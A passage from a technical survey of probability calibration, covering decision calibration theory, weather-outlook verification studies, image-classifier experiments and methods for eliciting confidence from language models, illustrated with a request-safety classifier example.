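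| Class-wise calibration | For one chosen answer, say that it is true, say that it is false, or abstain. A wrong "true" and a wrong "false" can have different costs. |
| Full calibration | All loss functions, with any set of actions. |

In the accept-or-abstain family, giving answer a has an expected loss of 1 − R_a, so the best answer to give is the top one, and the user should accept it when its confidence is above 1 − β. If abstaining has a loss of 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. Abstaining has a loss of β whatever the truth is, so a user can misjudge the loss only on accepted answers, where the error is the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Confidence calibration makes this gap zero above every threshold. Conversely, if the gap is zero above every threshold, it is also zero between any two thresholds, and therefore at every level of confidence.

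Calibrated confidence in the top answer is useful for deciding whether to answer at all, provided that one wrong answer is as bad as another. For example, it can help a quiz contestant decide whether to pass, or an assistant decide whether to hand a difficult question to a person. Zhao and colleagues describe such tasks as a tiny subset of the decisions people care about.

Even within this subset, the no-regret guarantee compares the user only with rules that apply a single threshold to every answer. In the earlier example of two equally common diseases, every confidence is 0.6, but the system's accuracy is 20% for disease 1 and 100% for disease 2. If abstaining costs 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, so the user always abstains and loses 0.3 per patient. A user who accepted disease 2 and abstained on disease 1 would lose only 0.15 per patient, so confidence calibration does not prevent regret relative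 to rules that treat the two answers differently.

The class-wise family is closer to a safety decision. Suppose an operator cares only whether a request is dangerous. The loss is 1,000 for answering a dangerous request, 20 for refusing a safe one, and 5 for taking the precaution with either. The best rule is to answer when the stated probability of "dangerous" is below 0.005, refuse when it is above 0.75, and take the precaution in between. Every rule in this family compares one answer's probability with two thresholds. Class-wise calibration makes the average of that probability correct above and below any threshold, so the argument from the accept-or-abstain family also applies here.

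Full calibration implies decision calibration for all losses, because if the true shares match every list, calculated and actual losses agree list by list. To show the converse, Zhao and colleagues consider a user who announces a list of probabilities and is penalized by the logarithmic score. This user's best action is to repeat the system's own list, so the user responds differently to every list. Decision calibration for all losses then covers a loss that equals 1 when the list is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and the request is dangerous, and 0 otherwise. The calculated and actual values of every such loss can agree only if the true shares match every list.

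Many ordinary decisions lie outside the two smaller families. The system with six reports in the previous section was both top-label and class-wise calibrated, although each of its lists was wrong. Two of those lists lead to bad choices if going ahead costs 1,000 when A is true, nothing when B is true and 10 when C is true, while a precaution costs 105:

| Report for (A, B, C) | True shares | Calculated loss of going ahead | Actual loss of going ahead |
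|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.15, 0.55, 0.30) | 103 | 153 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.05, 0.35, 0.60) | 106 | 56 |

The user goes ahead in the first row and takes the precaution in the second, and both choices are wrong. This happens even with only two actions and three answers, because the choice depends on a weighted sum of the probabilities, and neither top-label nor class-wise calibration constrains that sum.

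### The loss bound when errors are unequal

Suppose an operator receives only the top answer and its confidence, "benign, 97%", and that the system is top-label calibrated. Then 3% of the requests with this report are ambiguous or dangerous, in unknown proportions. In general, if a correct top answer costs nothing, the average loss from acting on a report with confidence q satisfies

(1 − q) × smallest loss ≤ average loss ≤ (1 − q) × largest loss

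where the smallest and largest losses are taken over the alternatives. With losses of 1 and 1,000, answering these requests costs between 0.03 and 30 on average. The precaution costs 5, so it may or may not be worth taking. The break-even point comes when about 0.5% of the requests are dangerous, or one in six of the system's errors. The report contains no information about which side of that point the requests are on.

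If the worst loss is 100 instead, the upper bound is 3. Answering then has a lower expected loss than the precaution even if every error is a dangerous request, so calibrating the top answer is enough. Higher confidence also lowers the bound. With a worst loss of 1,000, the bound drops below 5 once the confidence is above 0.995.

The bound requires top-label calibration. With confidence calibration alone, answers of "benign, 97%" could be wrong 6% of the time if the system gave other answers equally often at 97% confidence and those answers were always right. The average loss could then be as high as 60.

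An operator who can't narrow the range could prepare for the worst case. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who considers every set of true frequencies that a calibration guarantee allows and chooses the rule with the best worst-case result. In the example, this user takes the precaution when the worst loss is 1,000 and answers when it is 100. But if only 0.1% of the requests are dangerous, the operator accepts a loss of 5 each time to avoid an average loss of about 1.

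Caution may reduce the average benefit only slightly in some applications. Kiyani and colleagues tested a cautious rule on daily bicycle rental data, where the user chose how much capacity to provide. Under ordinary conditions, its average benefit was 0.463, against 0.474 for a rule that trusted the forecasts. When the researchers made outcomes as bad for the trusting rule as the calibration guarantee allowed, the cautious rule did better, with 0.412 against 0.393. This is one forecasting problem with a mild range of losses, so it provides little evidence about how much caution would reduce the average benefit when one error is a thousand times worse than another.

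### When the top answer is enough

A top-label calibrated answer and its confidence are enough to choose between acting on the answer and taking a precaution of fixed cost if any of these conditions holds:

- There are only two options, so the answer and its confidence determine the whole list.
- All the alternatives cost the same when the operator wrongly acts on the top answer. The two ends of the bound are then equal, and how the remaining probability is divided has no effect on the loss.
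- The worst loss is bounded tightly enough that (1 − q) × largest loss is below the cost of the precaution.

The result is more general when there are only two options. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos et al., 2025) notes that calibrated probabilities for a yes-or-no event provide both guarantees, which it calls "no surprises" and "no regrets", for every loss function and every set of actions.

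With three or more possible answers, the conditions cover only decisions about a single precaution whose loss is the same whichever answer is correct. A doctor who doubts the leading diagnosis may have to choose between a blood test that detects one alternative and a scan that detects another. The doctor then needs to know which alternative is more likely, even if missing either disease would be equally bad.

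The third condition also works in reverse. If the precaution costs less than (1 − q) × smallest loss, the operator should take it without needing more information. The top answer leaves the choice open only when the precaution's cost falls between the two ends of the bound. That range is wide when one error is far worse than the others, which is typical of safety problems.

### Asking about the dangerous answer directly

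When one alternative is much worse than the rest, an evaluator can ask a separate yes-or-no question, "Is this request dangerous?", and check whether the probability the system gives for "yes" is calibrated. If that probability, p, is calibrated, the expected loss from answering is 1,000 × p plus the loss from missed ambiguous requests. Among requests reported as "benign, 97%", the ambiguous ones add at most 0.03 on average, so the operator can ignore them and compare 1,000 × p with 5.

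The probability has to be accurate at very low values, and checking this takes a lot of data. Suppose an evaluator collects requests that the system considers very unlikely to be dangerous, has people read 300 of them, and finds no dangerous ones. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so the evaluator can rule out rates much above 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1%, answering costs about 10 per request, which is twice the cost of the precaution. The 300 clean cases therefore don't show that answering is the better choice.

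The number of clean cases needed to rule out a given rate is roughly 3 divided by that rate. For the break-even rate of 0.5% this is about 600, and for 0.1% it is about 3,000, since 0.999^3000 is also about 0.05. An evaluator should plan for more than the minimum, because even a safe group can contain a few dangerous requests. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 45% chance that 600 cases include at least one, and the evaluator then could not rule out the break-even rate. With 3,000 cases, the evaluator would expect to find about three, which is compatible with rates up to about 0.26%, still well below the break-even rate.

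These numbers cover a single group of similar stated probabilities, and each further group needs its own cases. In the previous section, 100 cases were enough to reveal a fourfold error because 8% of those requests were dangerous. Labeling mistakes also matter more when the event is rare. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless request in 500 as dangerous, they will add about six false cases to the three real ones. Adding known dangerous requests to the test set makes such requests easier to study, but it changes the frequencies that the probabilities should match, so the evaluator has to correct for it.

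Small calibration errors can also matter when the losses are large. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues cite a result by Hu and Wu for yes-or-no events. If the two possible outcomes of any action differ in loss by at most 1, the most a user could gain by correcting the probabilities is the expected calibration error, up to a constant factor. With losses that differ by 1,000, an error of 0.01 could therefore add around 10 to a user's loss per request. A developer who reports an error of 0.01 on the danger question has not shown that the probabilities are good enough for a choice that depends on a loss of 5.

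### Between top-label and full calibration

Calibration on one yes-or-no question is enough when only one answer is dangerous. A classifier with separate categories for weapons, fraud and self-harm, each with its own severity, needs a stronger form of calibration. Several definitions of calibration cover such cases without requiring every list of probabilities the classifier gives to be calibrated.

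Zhao and colleagues limit the number of actions instead of the kinds of loss. A user with K actions divides the possible lists of probabilities into K regions, one for each action. Expected loss is a weighted sum of probabilities, so the boundaries between regions are flat; with three options, they are straight lines across a triangle. Predictions are decision calibrated for all losses with K actions if, for every such division, the average probability given to each option in a region matches that option's true frequency there. This is weaker than full calibration because it concerns only averages over large groups of lists. The number of cases needed to test it grows only polynomially with the number of actions and options.

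The system with six reports fails this test with K = 2. In the decision above, the region for "go ahead" contains only the report (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), which gives A a probability of 0.1 although A is true 15% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues also correct predictions by repeatedly finding the division with the largest errors and shifting the probabilities in each region by the average error there, until no large error remains. Each round lowers the squared error of the predictions, so the process must end. A user with a particular K-action loss can then replace all the lists in a region with their average. This leaves at most K different lists, which are fully calibrated and lead to the same actions as before, so fully calibrating the original lists would not improve that user's choices. Kiyani and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through worst-case analysis. Once predictions are decision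 calibrated for a user's problem, trusting them is the best rule even for someone who prepares for the worst frequencies that the guarantee allows.

In practice, decision calibration is only approximate. Zhao and colleagues allow the calculated and actual losses to differ by a tolerance multiplied by the length of the largest loss vector, which is about 1,000 for the sorting system. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows an error of 10, twice the loss from taking the precaution, while a tolerance of 0.001 allows an error of 1.

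Computing time is a separate obstacle. Gopalan and colleagues' 2024 paper on multi-class calibration proved that, if a standard problem about random logical formulas is hard, no method can carry out this test and correction in time polynomial in the number of options, even with two actions. Finding the worst division is hard because a sharp boundary treats two almost identical lists differently, and the search is as hard as finding the best flat boundary between two classes in noisy data. Zhao and colleagues search with gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to find the worst case. The subset definition from Gopalan and colleagues, described in the previous section, makes the search feasible by replacing sharp boundaries with gradual weights, but this weakens the guarantee for a user whose action changes abruptly at a threshold.

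The hardness result matters less for safety classifiers because it concerns large numbers of options and users whose losses are unknown. With three categories, an evaluator can search the possible divisions thoroughly, and if the losses are known, no search is needed. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) requires accurate averages only in the regions defined by a finite list of known losses. For the operator of the sorting system, these regions are the requests that the rule would answer and those it would send for review. In each group, the evaluator compares every category's average stated probability with its actual share.

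*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) introduced utility calibration, a finer test for a known loss. Utility here is the loss with its sign reversed, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The evaluator calculates each case's expected utility from the stated probabilities, selects the cases whose expected utility falls in some interval, and compares their average expected utility with the average utility obtained. The utility calibration error is the largest difference over all intervals, with each difference weighted by the share of cases in the interval. In the sorting example, the evaluator would group requests by the expected loss from answering them, so reports that divide the remaining 3% differently would fall into different groups.

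A user who acts when expected utility is above some threshold can gain at most twice the error by reinterpreting the expected utilities in any way that keeps their order. The method also works with thousands of options, since the number of cases it needs doesn't depend on the number of options.

The number of cases needed does depend on the required precision. When the worst possible loss is 1,000, a loss of 1 corresponds to an error of 0.001, and the general guarantee would require roughly a million cases to measure that. The guarantee is pessimistic when the bad outcome is rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, about 4,000 cases are enough to estimate the average in one group to within 0.001.

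Hegazy and colleagues show that an evaluator can check any one utility efficiently, but that finding the worst utility in a large family faces the same computational barrier as decision calibration. They suggest drawing many utilities at random and reporting the distribution of errors. This could mislead a safety evaluation, because randomly drawn utilities seldom include one where a single outcome is a thousand times worse than the others. An operator who knows the relevant losses should test those.

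Utility calibration can also miss errors that cancel out. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) studies options arranged in a tree. The sorting system could first separate benign requests from the rest, then divide the rest into ambiguous and dangerous. Suppose it reports probabilities of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) for benign, ambiguous and dangerous, and the true shares are (0.94, 0.05, 0.01). The calculated loss from answering is 10.02 and the actual loss is 10.05, so the test detects almost no error. But the system has reported half the true share of non-benign requests and twice the true proportion of those that are dangerous. A developer who corrected only the first branch would raise the calculated loss to about 20, roughly twice the actual loss.

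Futami and colleagues divide the gap between actual and calculated loss into one contribution per branch and test each contribution separately. Here the contributions are about +10 and −10. They cancel, so the calculated loss is still right, and an operator can ignore these errors as long as the loss assigned to each outcome stays fixed. The errors matter when those assigned losses change or when someone tries to repair the model.

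### Averages and single cases

All these guarantees hold on average over many cases. Zhao and colleagues describe theirs as a promise from the developer to the hospital, which treats many patients, and warn that the hospital can't pass it on to each patient. The decision rules they consider also use only the stated probabilities, so a user who knows something else about the case may do better.

Two systems can both be perfectly calibrated and still recommend different actions for the same request. Suppose a request can have two warning signs, a risky topic and a new account, and the four combinations are equally common. No requests with neither sign are dangerous, while 0.4% of those with only one sign are, and 2% of those with both. One system looks only at the topic. It gives "dangerous" a probability of 1.2% when the topic is risky and 0.2% when it isn't, which are the correct averages.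 The other system looks only at the account, and gives 1.2% when the account is new and 0.2% when it isn't, which are also correct.

With a break-even point of 0.5%, the systems disagree about every request with exactly one sign, which is half of all requests. Du and colleagues note that decision calibration doesn't rule out such disagreements, and they propose a procedure that adjusts two models until they agree on nearly all cases. But the probability they agree on can still be wrong for an individual case. If both systems used only the topic, they would agree on everything and still give a probability of 0.2% to a group of requests of which 0.4% are dangerous. An evaluator who suspects that such a group exists has to test calibration within it, which takes additional labeled cases.

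## Measurements on weather forecasts and image classifiers

Since the early 1980s, the US weather service has issued long-range outlooks that give probabilities to several categories at once, and it finds out afterwards which category occurred. Researchers have also tested image classifiers on photographs with known labels. They can use both kinds of record to measure how much miscalibration they would miss by checking only the top answer.

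### Every category of a seasonal outlook

The Climate Prediction Center, part of the US National Weather Service, publishes outlooks for temperature and precipitation up to about a year ahead. Each outlook assigns probabilities to three categories: below normal, near normal and above normal. The boundaries come from a 30-year reference period in which each category occurred a third of the time, so a forecaster with no further information assigns each a probability of 1/3.

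*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) compared four years of these outlooks with the weather in 102 areas of the contiguous United States. In effect, the forecasters published a top answer and a confidence, because the maps gave a probability only for the most likely of three categories and a fixed rule set the other two. If "below normal" had a probability of 1/2, "near normal" stayed at 1/3 and "above normal" got the remaining 1/6.

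Wilks plotted one calibration curve for the below-normal probabilities and another for the above-normal ones. Both curves used every outlook, whether or not the category was the top answer, so they test class-wise calibration. Wilks left out "near normal" because forecasters rarely moved that probability far from 1/3.

Wilks and Godfrey (2002), in *Diagnostic Verification of the IRI Net Assessment Forecasts, 1997–2000*, checked all three categories in global outlooks that the International Research Institute for Climate Prediction (IRI) issued four times a year. The table shows both studies' averages for three-month seasons at the shortest lead times.

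| Outlook | Category | Average stated probability | Share of cases in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| US temperature | Cool | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| | Warm | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| US precipitation | Dry | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| | Wet | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Global temperature | Cool | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| | Near normal | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| | Warm | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Global precipitation | Dry | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| | Near normal | 0.34 | 0.34 |
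| | Wet | 0.33 | 0.29 |

At every lead time, the US forecasters gave too much probability to cool and dry seasons and too little to warm and wet ones. The years 1995 to 1998 were warmer and wetter than the reference period, 1961 to 1990, and on the whole the forecasters didn't anticipate this. The global temperature outlooks were biased even more strongly toward cool seasons. In Africa, they gave warm seasons an average probability of 0.42, but warm seasons occurred about 80% of the time. The global precipitation outlooks gave slightly too much probability to wet seasons.

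These biases made the US outlooks look almost worthless on a single overall score. But the curves for each category showed that seasons with a higher stated probability of warmth turned out warm more often, so a user who knew about the bias could have corrected for it. In the seasonal precipitation outlooks for more than about three months ahead, however, dry seasons became less common as their stated probability rose.

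A plot of the top category alone could have missed much of the temperature error. According to the straight lines Wilks and Godfrey fitted to the global outlooks, cool seasons given a probability of 0.5 occurred about 20% of the time, and warm seasons given the same probability occurred about 70% of the time. If forecasters had named each as the top category equally often at that probability, the pooled accuracy would have been 45%, close to the stated 50%. The real outlooks leaned toward warm seasons, so the errors would have canceled less, but pooling would still have mixed two large errors with opposite signs.

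An average can also hide an error within one category. The global outlooks had no overall bias for "near normal" precipitation. In the tropics, its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated below 1/3, when a wet or dry season was the most likely result. Above 1/3, when "near normal" was the top answer, the probabilities had almost no relation to how often it occurred.

Wilks and Godfrey call their conclusions tentative. Their data cover less than one cycle of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that drives much of the predictable variation in seasonal weather. Neighboring places also tend to have similar forecasts and similar weather, so thousands of grid points provide far fewer independent cases.

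### Murphy's partition for several categories

Separate calibration curves for each category ignore which probabilities appeared together, so they can't establish full calibration. Murphy's division of the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty extends to whole lists of probabilities. Jupp, Lowe and colleagues (2012) describe this division for three categories in *On the visualization, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts*.

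Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same list r. Let o_a be the share of cases in a group where category a occurred, and let ō_a be its share over all cases. The two-outcome formula applies to each category separately. Adding up the categories, with each group weighted by its size, gives

many-outcome Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

- reliability is the weighted average of Σ (r_a − o_a)²,
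- resolution is the weighted average of Σ (o_a − ō_a)²,
- uncertainty is Σ ō_a(1 − ō_a).

Unlike the two-outcome version, this one groups forecasts by their whole list of probabilities, so the reliability term is zero only if the forecasts are fully calibrated. In the earlier sorting example, the system reported (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for benign, ambiguous and dangerous when the true shares were (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). That group contributes 0 + 0.06² + 0.06² = 0.0072 to the average, whereas a reliability term computed from the confidence alone would be zero.

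Jupp and colleagues stress that if an analyst puts similar lists into one bin, the identity holds only when every forecast in the bin equals the value at the bin's center.

### The calibration simplex

A forecast of three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in an equilateral triangle, with one corner per category. Each category's probability is proportional to the point's distance from the side opposite its corner. A forecast that is certain of one category therefore lies at that category's corner, and a forecast with equal probabilities lies at the center.

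In *An Extension of the Reliability Diagram for 3-Category Probability Forecasts*, Wilks used this triangle to build a graph called the calibration simplex. It rounds each probability to the nearest ninth, which leaves 55 possible lists, and gives each list a hexagon. Each hexagon has a dot whose area is proportional to the number of forecasts with that list. If those forecasts are calibrated, the dot sits in the middle of the hexagon. Otherwise it moves toward the triangle's corners for the categories that occurred more often than stated. For example, if "above normal" occurred 0.2 more often than stated and the other two categories each occurred 0.1 less often, the dot moves straight toward the "above normal" corner.

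The pattern of the dots identifies the kind of error:

- Overconfidence shifts the dots toward the center of the triangle.
- Underconfidence shifts them outward, toward the corners.
- A constant bias shifts them all in the same direction.

In the sorting example, the dot would move toward "dangerous", parallel to the side between "ambiguous" and "dangerous". Its distance from that side would not change, so a plot of the confidence in "benign" shows no error.

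Wilks applied the graph to Climate Prediction Center outlooks for 6 to 10 days ahead, issued between 2001 and 2012. The outlooks included 413,773 temperature forecasts, counting each weather station separately. The most common list of probabilities, used in 35% of these forecasts, gave 1/3 to every category. This list has no top answer, so a confidence plot could include these forecasts only by breaking the tie arbitrarily. The simplex still shows a clear error in them, because below-normal temperatures occurred in about 25% of these cases, near-normal in 39% and above-normal in 36%. Across the other lists, typical errors were between 1/9 and 2/9.

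In the precipitation outlooks for the same period, by contrast, forecasters gave "below normal" too little probability and the other two categories too much, by roughly equal amounts, as shown by the dots moving toward the "below normal" corner. When forecasters gave "near normal" a probability of 4/9 or more, they were strongly overconfident.

A grid of ninths is too coarse for a safety classifier. Any probability below 1/18, or about 0.056, rounds to zero, so a 5% chance of danger and a 0.1% chance would look the same on the graph. An evaluator could use a finer grid near the "benign" corner, but would need more cases there.

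### The ternary reliability diagram

Jupp and colleagues use the same triangle but draw the error differently. A black circle marks the forecaster's stated list, a red circle marks how often each of the three categories occurred, and a line joins the two. The line's length measures the error for that list, and its direction shows which categories had too much or too little probability. If many neighboring lines point the same way, the forecaster is misjudging the same category across a range of forecasts. A small triangle beside the main one shows how often the forecaster used each part of the range.

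Their example uses retrospective rainfall forecasts for a region of South America, covering January to March of each year from 1981 to 2005. On their scale, which is half the many-outcome Brier score, the forecasts scored 0.324. Always stating 1/3 for each category would have scored 0.333. The forecasts' resolution improved their score by 0.034, but miscalibration (a reliability term of 0.025) canceled about three quarters of that improvement.

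Jupp and colleagues then corrected the lists with a quadratic function, which moves the black circles but not the red ones. The reliability term fell to 0.008 and the score to 0.307, close to the 0.299 that perfect calibration would give. They appear to have fitted the function to the same forecasts they scored, in which case the improvement would probably be smaller in new seasons.

The paper also criticizes forecast maps that color each place by its most likely category. Such a map gives the same color to a forecast of (1, 0, 0), which is certain, and a forecast of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), which provides almost no information.

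Both graphs group forecasts by the stated list, but an analyst can group them in other ways. Bröcker (2008), in *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts*, used rank histograms, which count how often the observed temperature falls in each of several ranges that are equally likely according to the forecast. A reliable forecaster produces a flat histogram, but so can an unreliable one if errors in different situations cancel. Bröcker therefore sorted medium-range temperature forecasts by the size of the error they implied and drew a histogram for each group. The forecasts that implied the largest errors were particularly unreliable.

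### Four networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Gupta and Ramdas tested four neural network image classifiers with designs from 2016 and 2017: ResNet-50, ResNet-110, Wide-ResNet-26-10 and DenseNet-121. They used images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 60,000 small photographs each, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. These networks are far weaker than current models, but they return a probability for every class, so an evaluator can apply several definitions of calibration to the same answers.

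Gupta and Ramdas computed the confidence error and the top-label error of each network on CIFAR-10, with every number of bins from 5 to 25. The top-label error was often two to three times the confidence error.

For example, ResNet-50's answers with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 had an average confidence of 0.545 and almost the same accuracy, so their point on the confidence diagram lay nearly on the diagonal. But the network was right only about 20% of the time when it named one class, and about 90% of the time when it named another.

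Some of this difference is probably due to chance. About 92% of the 10,000 test images had a confidence above 0.9, which left around 800 images for the remaining bins. If these were spread evenly, each class would have about ten images in each bin, and accuracy varies a lot in such small groups. Splitting the data into smaller groups also raises the measured error, because chance gaps in either direction add to it. With ten classes, even a perfectly calibrated network could have a measured top-label error about three times its confidence error. For ResNet-50, a rough estimate of the top-label error from chance alone is 0.01. Gupta and Ramdas measured 0.025, using 15 bins.

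The answers with confidence above 0.9 provide stronger evidence. Across all classes pooled, the gap between confidence and accuracy for these answers was about 0.01, but for one class it was about 0.05. That class accounted for about 8% of all test images, or roughly 800, and chance would rarely produce a gap of even 0.02 in a group that size. The top-label error is therefore real for this network, although the ratio of two to three overstates it.

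### Losses on skin lesions and ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues measured whether a user could predict the loss from acting on a classifier's probabilities. They trained a DenseNet-121 network to about 90% accuracy on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven diagnostic categories. In their main example, a hospital chooses whether to treat a patient. Failing to treat a malignant lesion has a high loss, and treating a harmless one has a moderate loss. The hospital uses the stated probabilities to choose an action and calculate its expected loss.

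Across repeated random splits of the data, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the loss it had calculated. After Zhao and colleagues corrected the probabilities with their method for decision calibration, the two losses almost matched.

They also drew 500 loss functions at random, with three possible actions, and recorded the average and the largest gap between calculated and actual loss. They compared their method with two others:

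- Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. This makes every list more or less confident but never changes the order of the answers.
- Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible function to the whole list of probabilities.

Every method worked better after temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, so the researchers applied it first in all cases. The loss estimates were still off after this correction. The researchers' method then reduced both gaps in about five rounds, and by more than Dirichlet calibration did.

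The main benefit was that a hospital could have estimated the loss from its decisions much more accurately in advance. The decisions themselves would have been nearly the same. The actual loss fell only slightly, accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, and the squared error of the probabilities fell by 0.010.

On ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, Zhao and colleagues used publicly available networks and varied the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. They fitted the corrections on 40,000 images and tested them on another 10,000. Their method still reduced the gap at 1,000 classes, but by less. It also needed more rounds and overfitted more easily. Dirichlet calibration helped with 10 classes but became much less effective as the number grew.

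The random losses came from a normal distribution, so they have the same weakness for safety work as randomly drawn utilities. The treatment example is closer to a safety decision, but it uses only one loss function on one data set.

### Rankings that depend on the definition

A developer who wants to correct a miscalibrated model has to choose a method, and the best choice depends on which definition of calibration the evaluator tests. Hegazy and colleagues compared five methods in 2025. For a vision transformer, a more recent kind of image network, they report these errors on ImageNet with 1,000 classes:

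| Method | Confidence error | Rank | Class-wise error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0945 | – | 0.000247 | – |
| Patching | 0.0111 | 1 | 0.000156 | 5 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.0138 | 2 | 0.000135 | 2 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0212 | 3 | 0.000150 | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0317 | 4 | 0.000112 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 0.0346 | 5 | 0.000155 | 4 |

Patching, the researchers' own method, repeatedly finds the largest utility calibration error and corrects it. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as the stated probability rises, and vector scaling adjusts each class's score separately. Patching has the lowest confidence error of the five and, by a small margin, the highest class-wise error. Isotonic regression has the lowest class-wise error but only the fourth-lowest confidence error. The class-wise errors look small because they are averages over 1,000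 classes, whose average probability is 0.001. Before correction, the class-wise error was about a quarter of that average probability.

Correcting the confidence in the top answer can leave the other probabilities as wrong as before. Temperature scaling cut a text classifier's confidence error from 0.031 to 0.014 on Yahoo Answers questions with ten possible topics, but the class-wise error stayed at about 0.010.

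Patching can even appear to worsen class-wise calibration. For a ResNet on ImageNet, it cut the confidence error from 0.086 to 0.013, while the class-wise error rose by about 40%. However, a class-wise measure that doesn't rely on fixed bins hardly changed, so the increase may be partly due to how the error was computed. Dirichlet calibration reduced this network's accuracy from 80.5% to 1%, although it had come second on both measures for the vision transformer.

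The correction methods rank differently again under decision-based measures. For the vision transformer, Hegazy and colleagues drew 1,500 random payoff rules of two types. Vector scaling gave the most accurate payoff estimates when the payoff depended on how highly the model had ranked the true class, but the least accurate when each true class had its own fixed payoff. In several of their other experiments, correction methods increased the errors across such rules above their uncorrected level.

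Gupta and Ramdas found a similar reversal. Histogram binning replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed in its bin on separate images. Developers usually then rescale the results to add up to 1. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the rescaled version had the lowest top-label error of the methods tested, 0.018, but the highest class-wise error, 0.0050, which was worse than no correction. Without rescaling, the class-wise error was 0.0028, the lowest of all, but the probabilities no longer add up to 1, which is awkward for an operator who wants to calculate an expected loss from them.

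### From photographs and weather to dangerous requests

These measurements show that a model can be well calibrated on its top answer and badly calibrated on the alternatives, and that an evaluator can detect this with ordinary data. They are much less informative about how large the problem would be for a rare and dangerous answer. Weather forecasters defined their three categories to be equally common, and CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each class, but dangerous requests may be far rarer.

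The classifier experiments also drew the images for correction and for testing from the same collection, so they did not test whether the corrections still work when the population changes. In the seasonal outlooks, a shift in climate over a few decades was enough to produce errors of 0.25 in the average probability of a warm season. The requests sent to a chatbot can change within weeks, and some users deliberately write them to look harmless.

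Finally, a thermometer settles whether a season was warm, whereas a reviewer often has to judge whether a request was dangerous.

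## Benchmarks: how confidence is elicited from language models

A language model returns text, unlike an image classifier, which returns a probability for every class. An evaluator therefore has to read a probability from the model's internal calculations, ask for it in the prompt, or infer it from repeated answers. Some of these methods also give probabilities for the answers the model did not choose, but benchmarks usually discard them.

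### Token probabilities of the options

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If a prompt lists the options under letters, the evaluator can read off the probability of each letter. For the sorting system, the prompt could show the request, list "(A) benign, (B) ambiguous, (C) dangerous" and end with "Answer:". The probability of answer a is then

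R_a = P(letter of a) ÷ sum of P over all the letters

One run yields the whole list of probabilities, so the evaluator can test any definition of calibration. Some commercial services don't return token probabilities, however, so evaluators can't use this method with them.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) used this format to provide the first strong evidence that large language models can be well calibrated. It tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt listed the lettered options first. Without that list, different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", split its probability. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly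 worse, so a safety classifier with a catch-all category may have the same problem.

Kadavath and colleagues included the probabilities of all the options in their calibration charts, but computed the expected calibration error (ECE) from only the most likely option, to match other work. The ECE, which readers could compare across papers, therefore leaves out how well the probabilities of the other options were calibrated.

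Most of these models had not yet been trained on human feedback, which developers use to make a model more helpful but which can distort its token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked miscalibrated, but that a simple temperature adjustment corrected most of the error. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that training on human feedback generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

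### Asking whether a proposed answer is true

For questions without a list of options, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer and then judge it. They called the resulting probability P(True). In the version that Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use, the prompt shows the question and a candidate answer and tells the model to output only "Yes" or "No". Then

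P(True) = P("Yes") ÷ (P("Yes") + P("No"))

This method takes one more short call to the model, and it gives the probability of one candidate answer without showing how the rest is divided among the others. The candidate doesn't have to be the model's own answer. An evaluator can propose "dangerous" for every request, which turns each one into a direct yes-or-no question. This suits a decision where one kind of error is very serious.

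Models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, which makes those answers harder for them to evaluate. In the 2022 tests, P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but less so without them. It also improved when the model was given several of its own sampled answers before evaluating one of them.

### One stated number

The simplest method is to ask for verbalized confidence, a probability that the model writes in its reply. A prompt for the sorting system could be: "Classify this request as benign, ambiguous or dangerous, and give the probability, from 0 to 100, that your answer is correct." This works with any model that writes text, but it gives only the combined probability of the two labels the model didn't choose.

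Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to show that a model could state its confidence in words with reasonable calibration. They trained GPT-3 to do this on arithmetic problems, and scored only the probability it stated for the answer it gave. A year later, Tian and colleagues showed that chatbots could do it without special training. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for a probability estimated from repeated samples.

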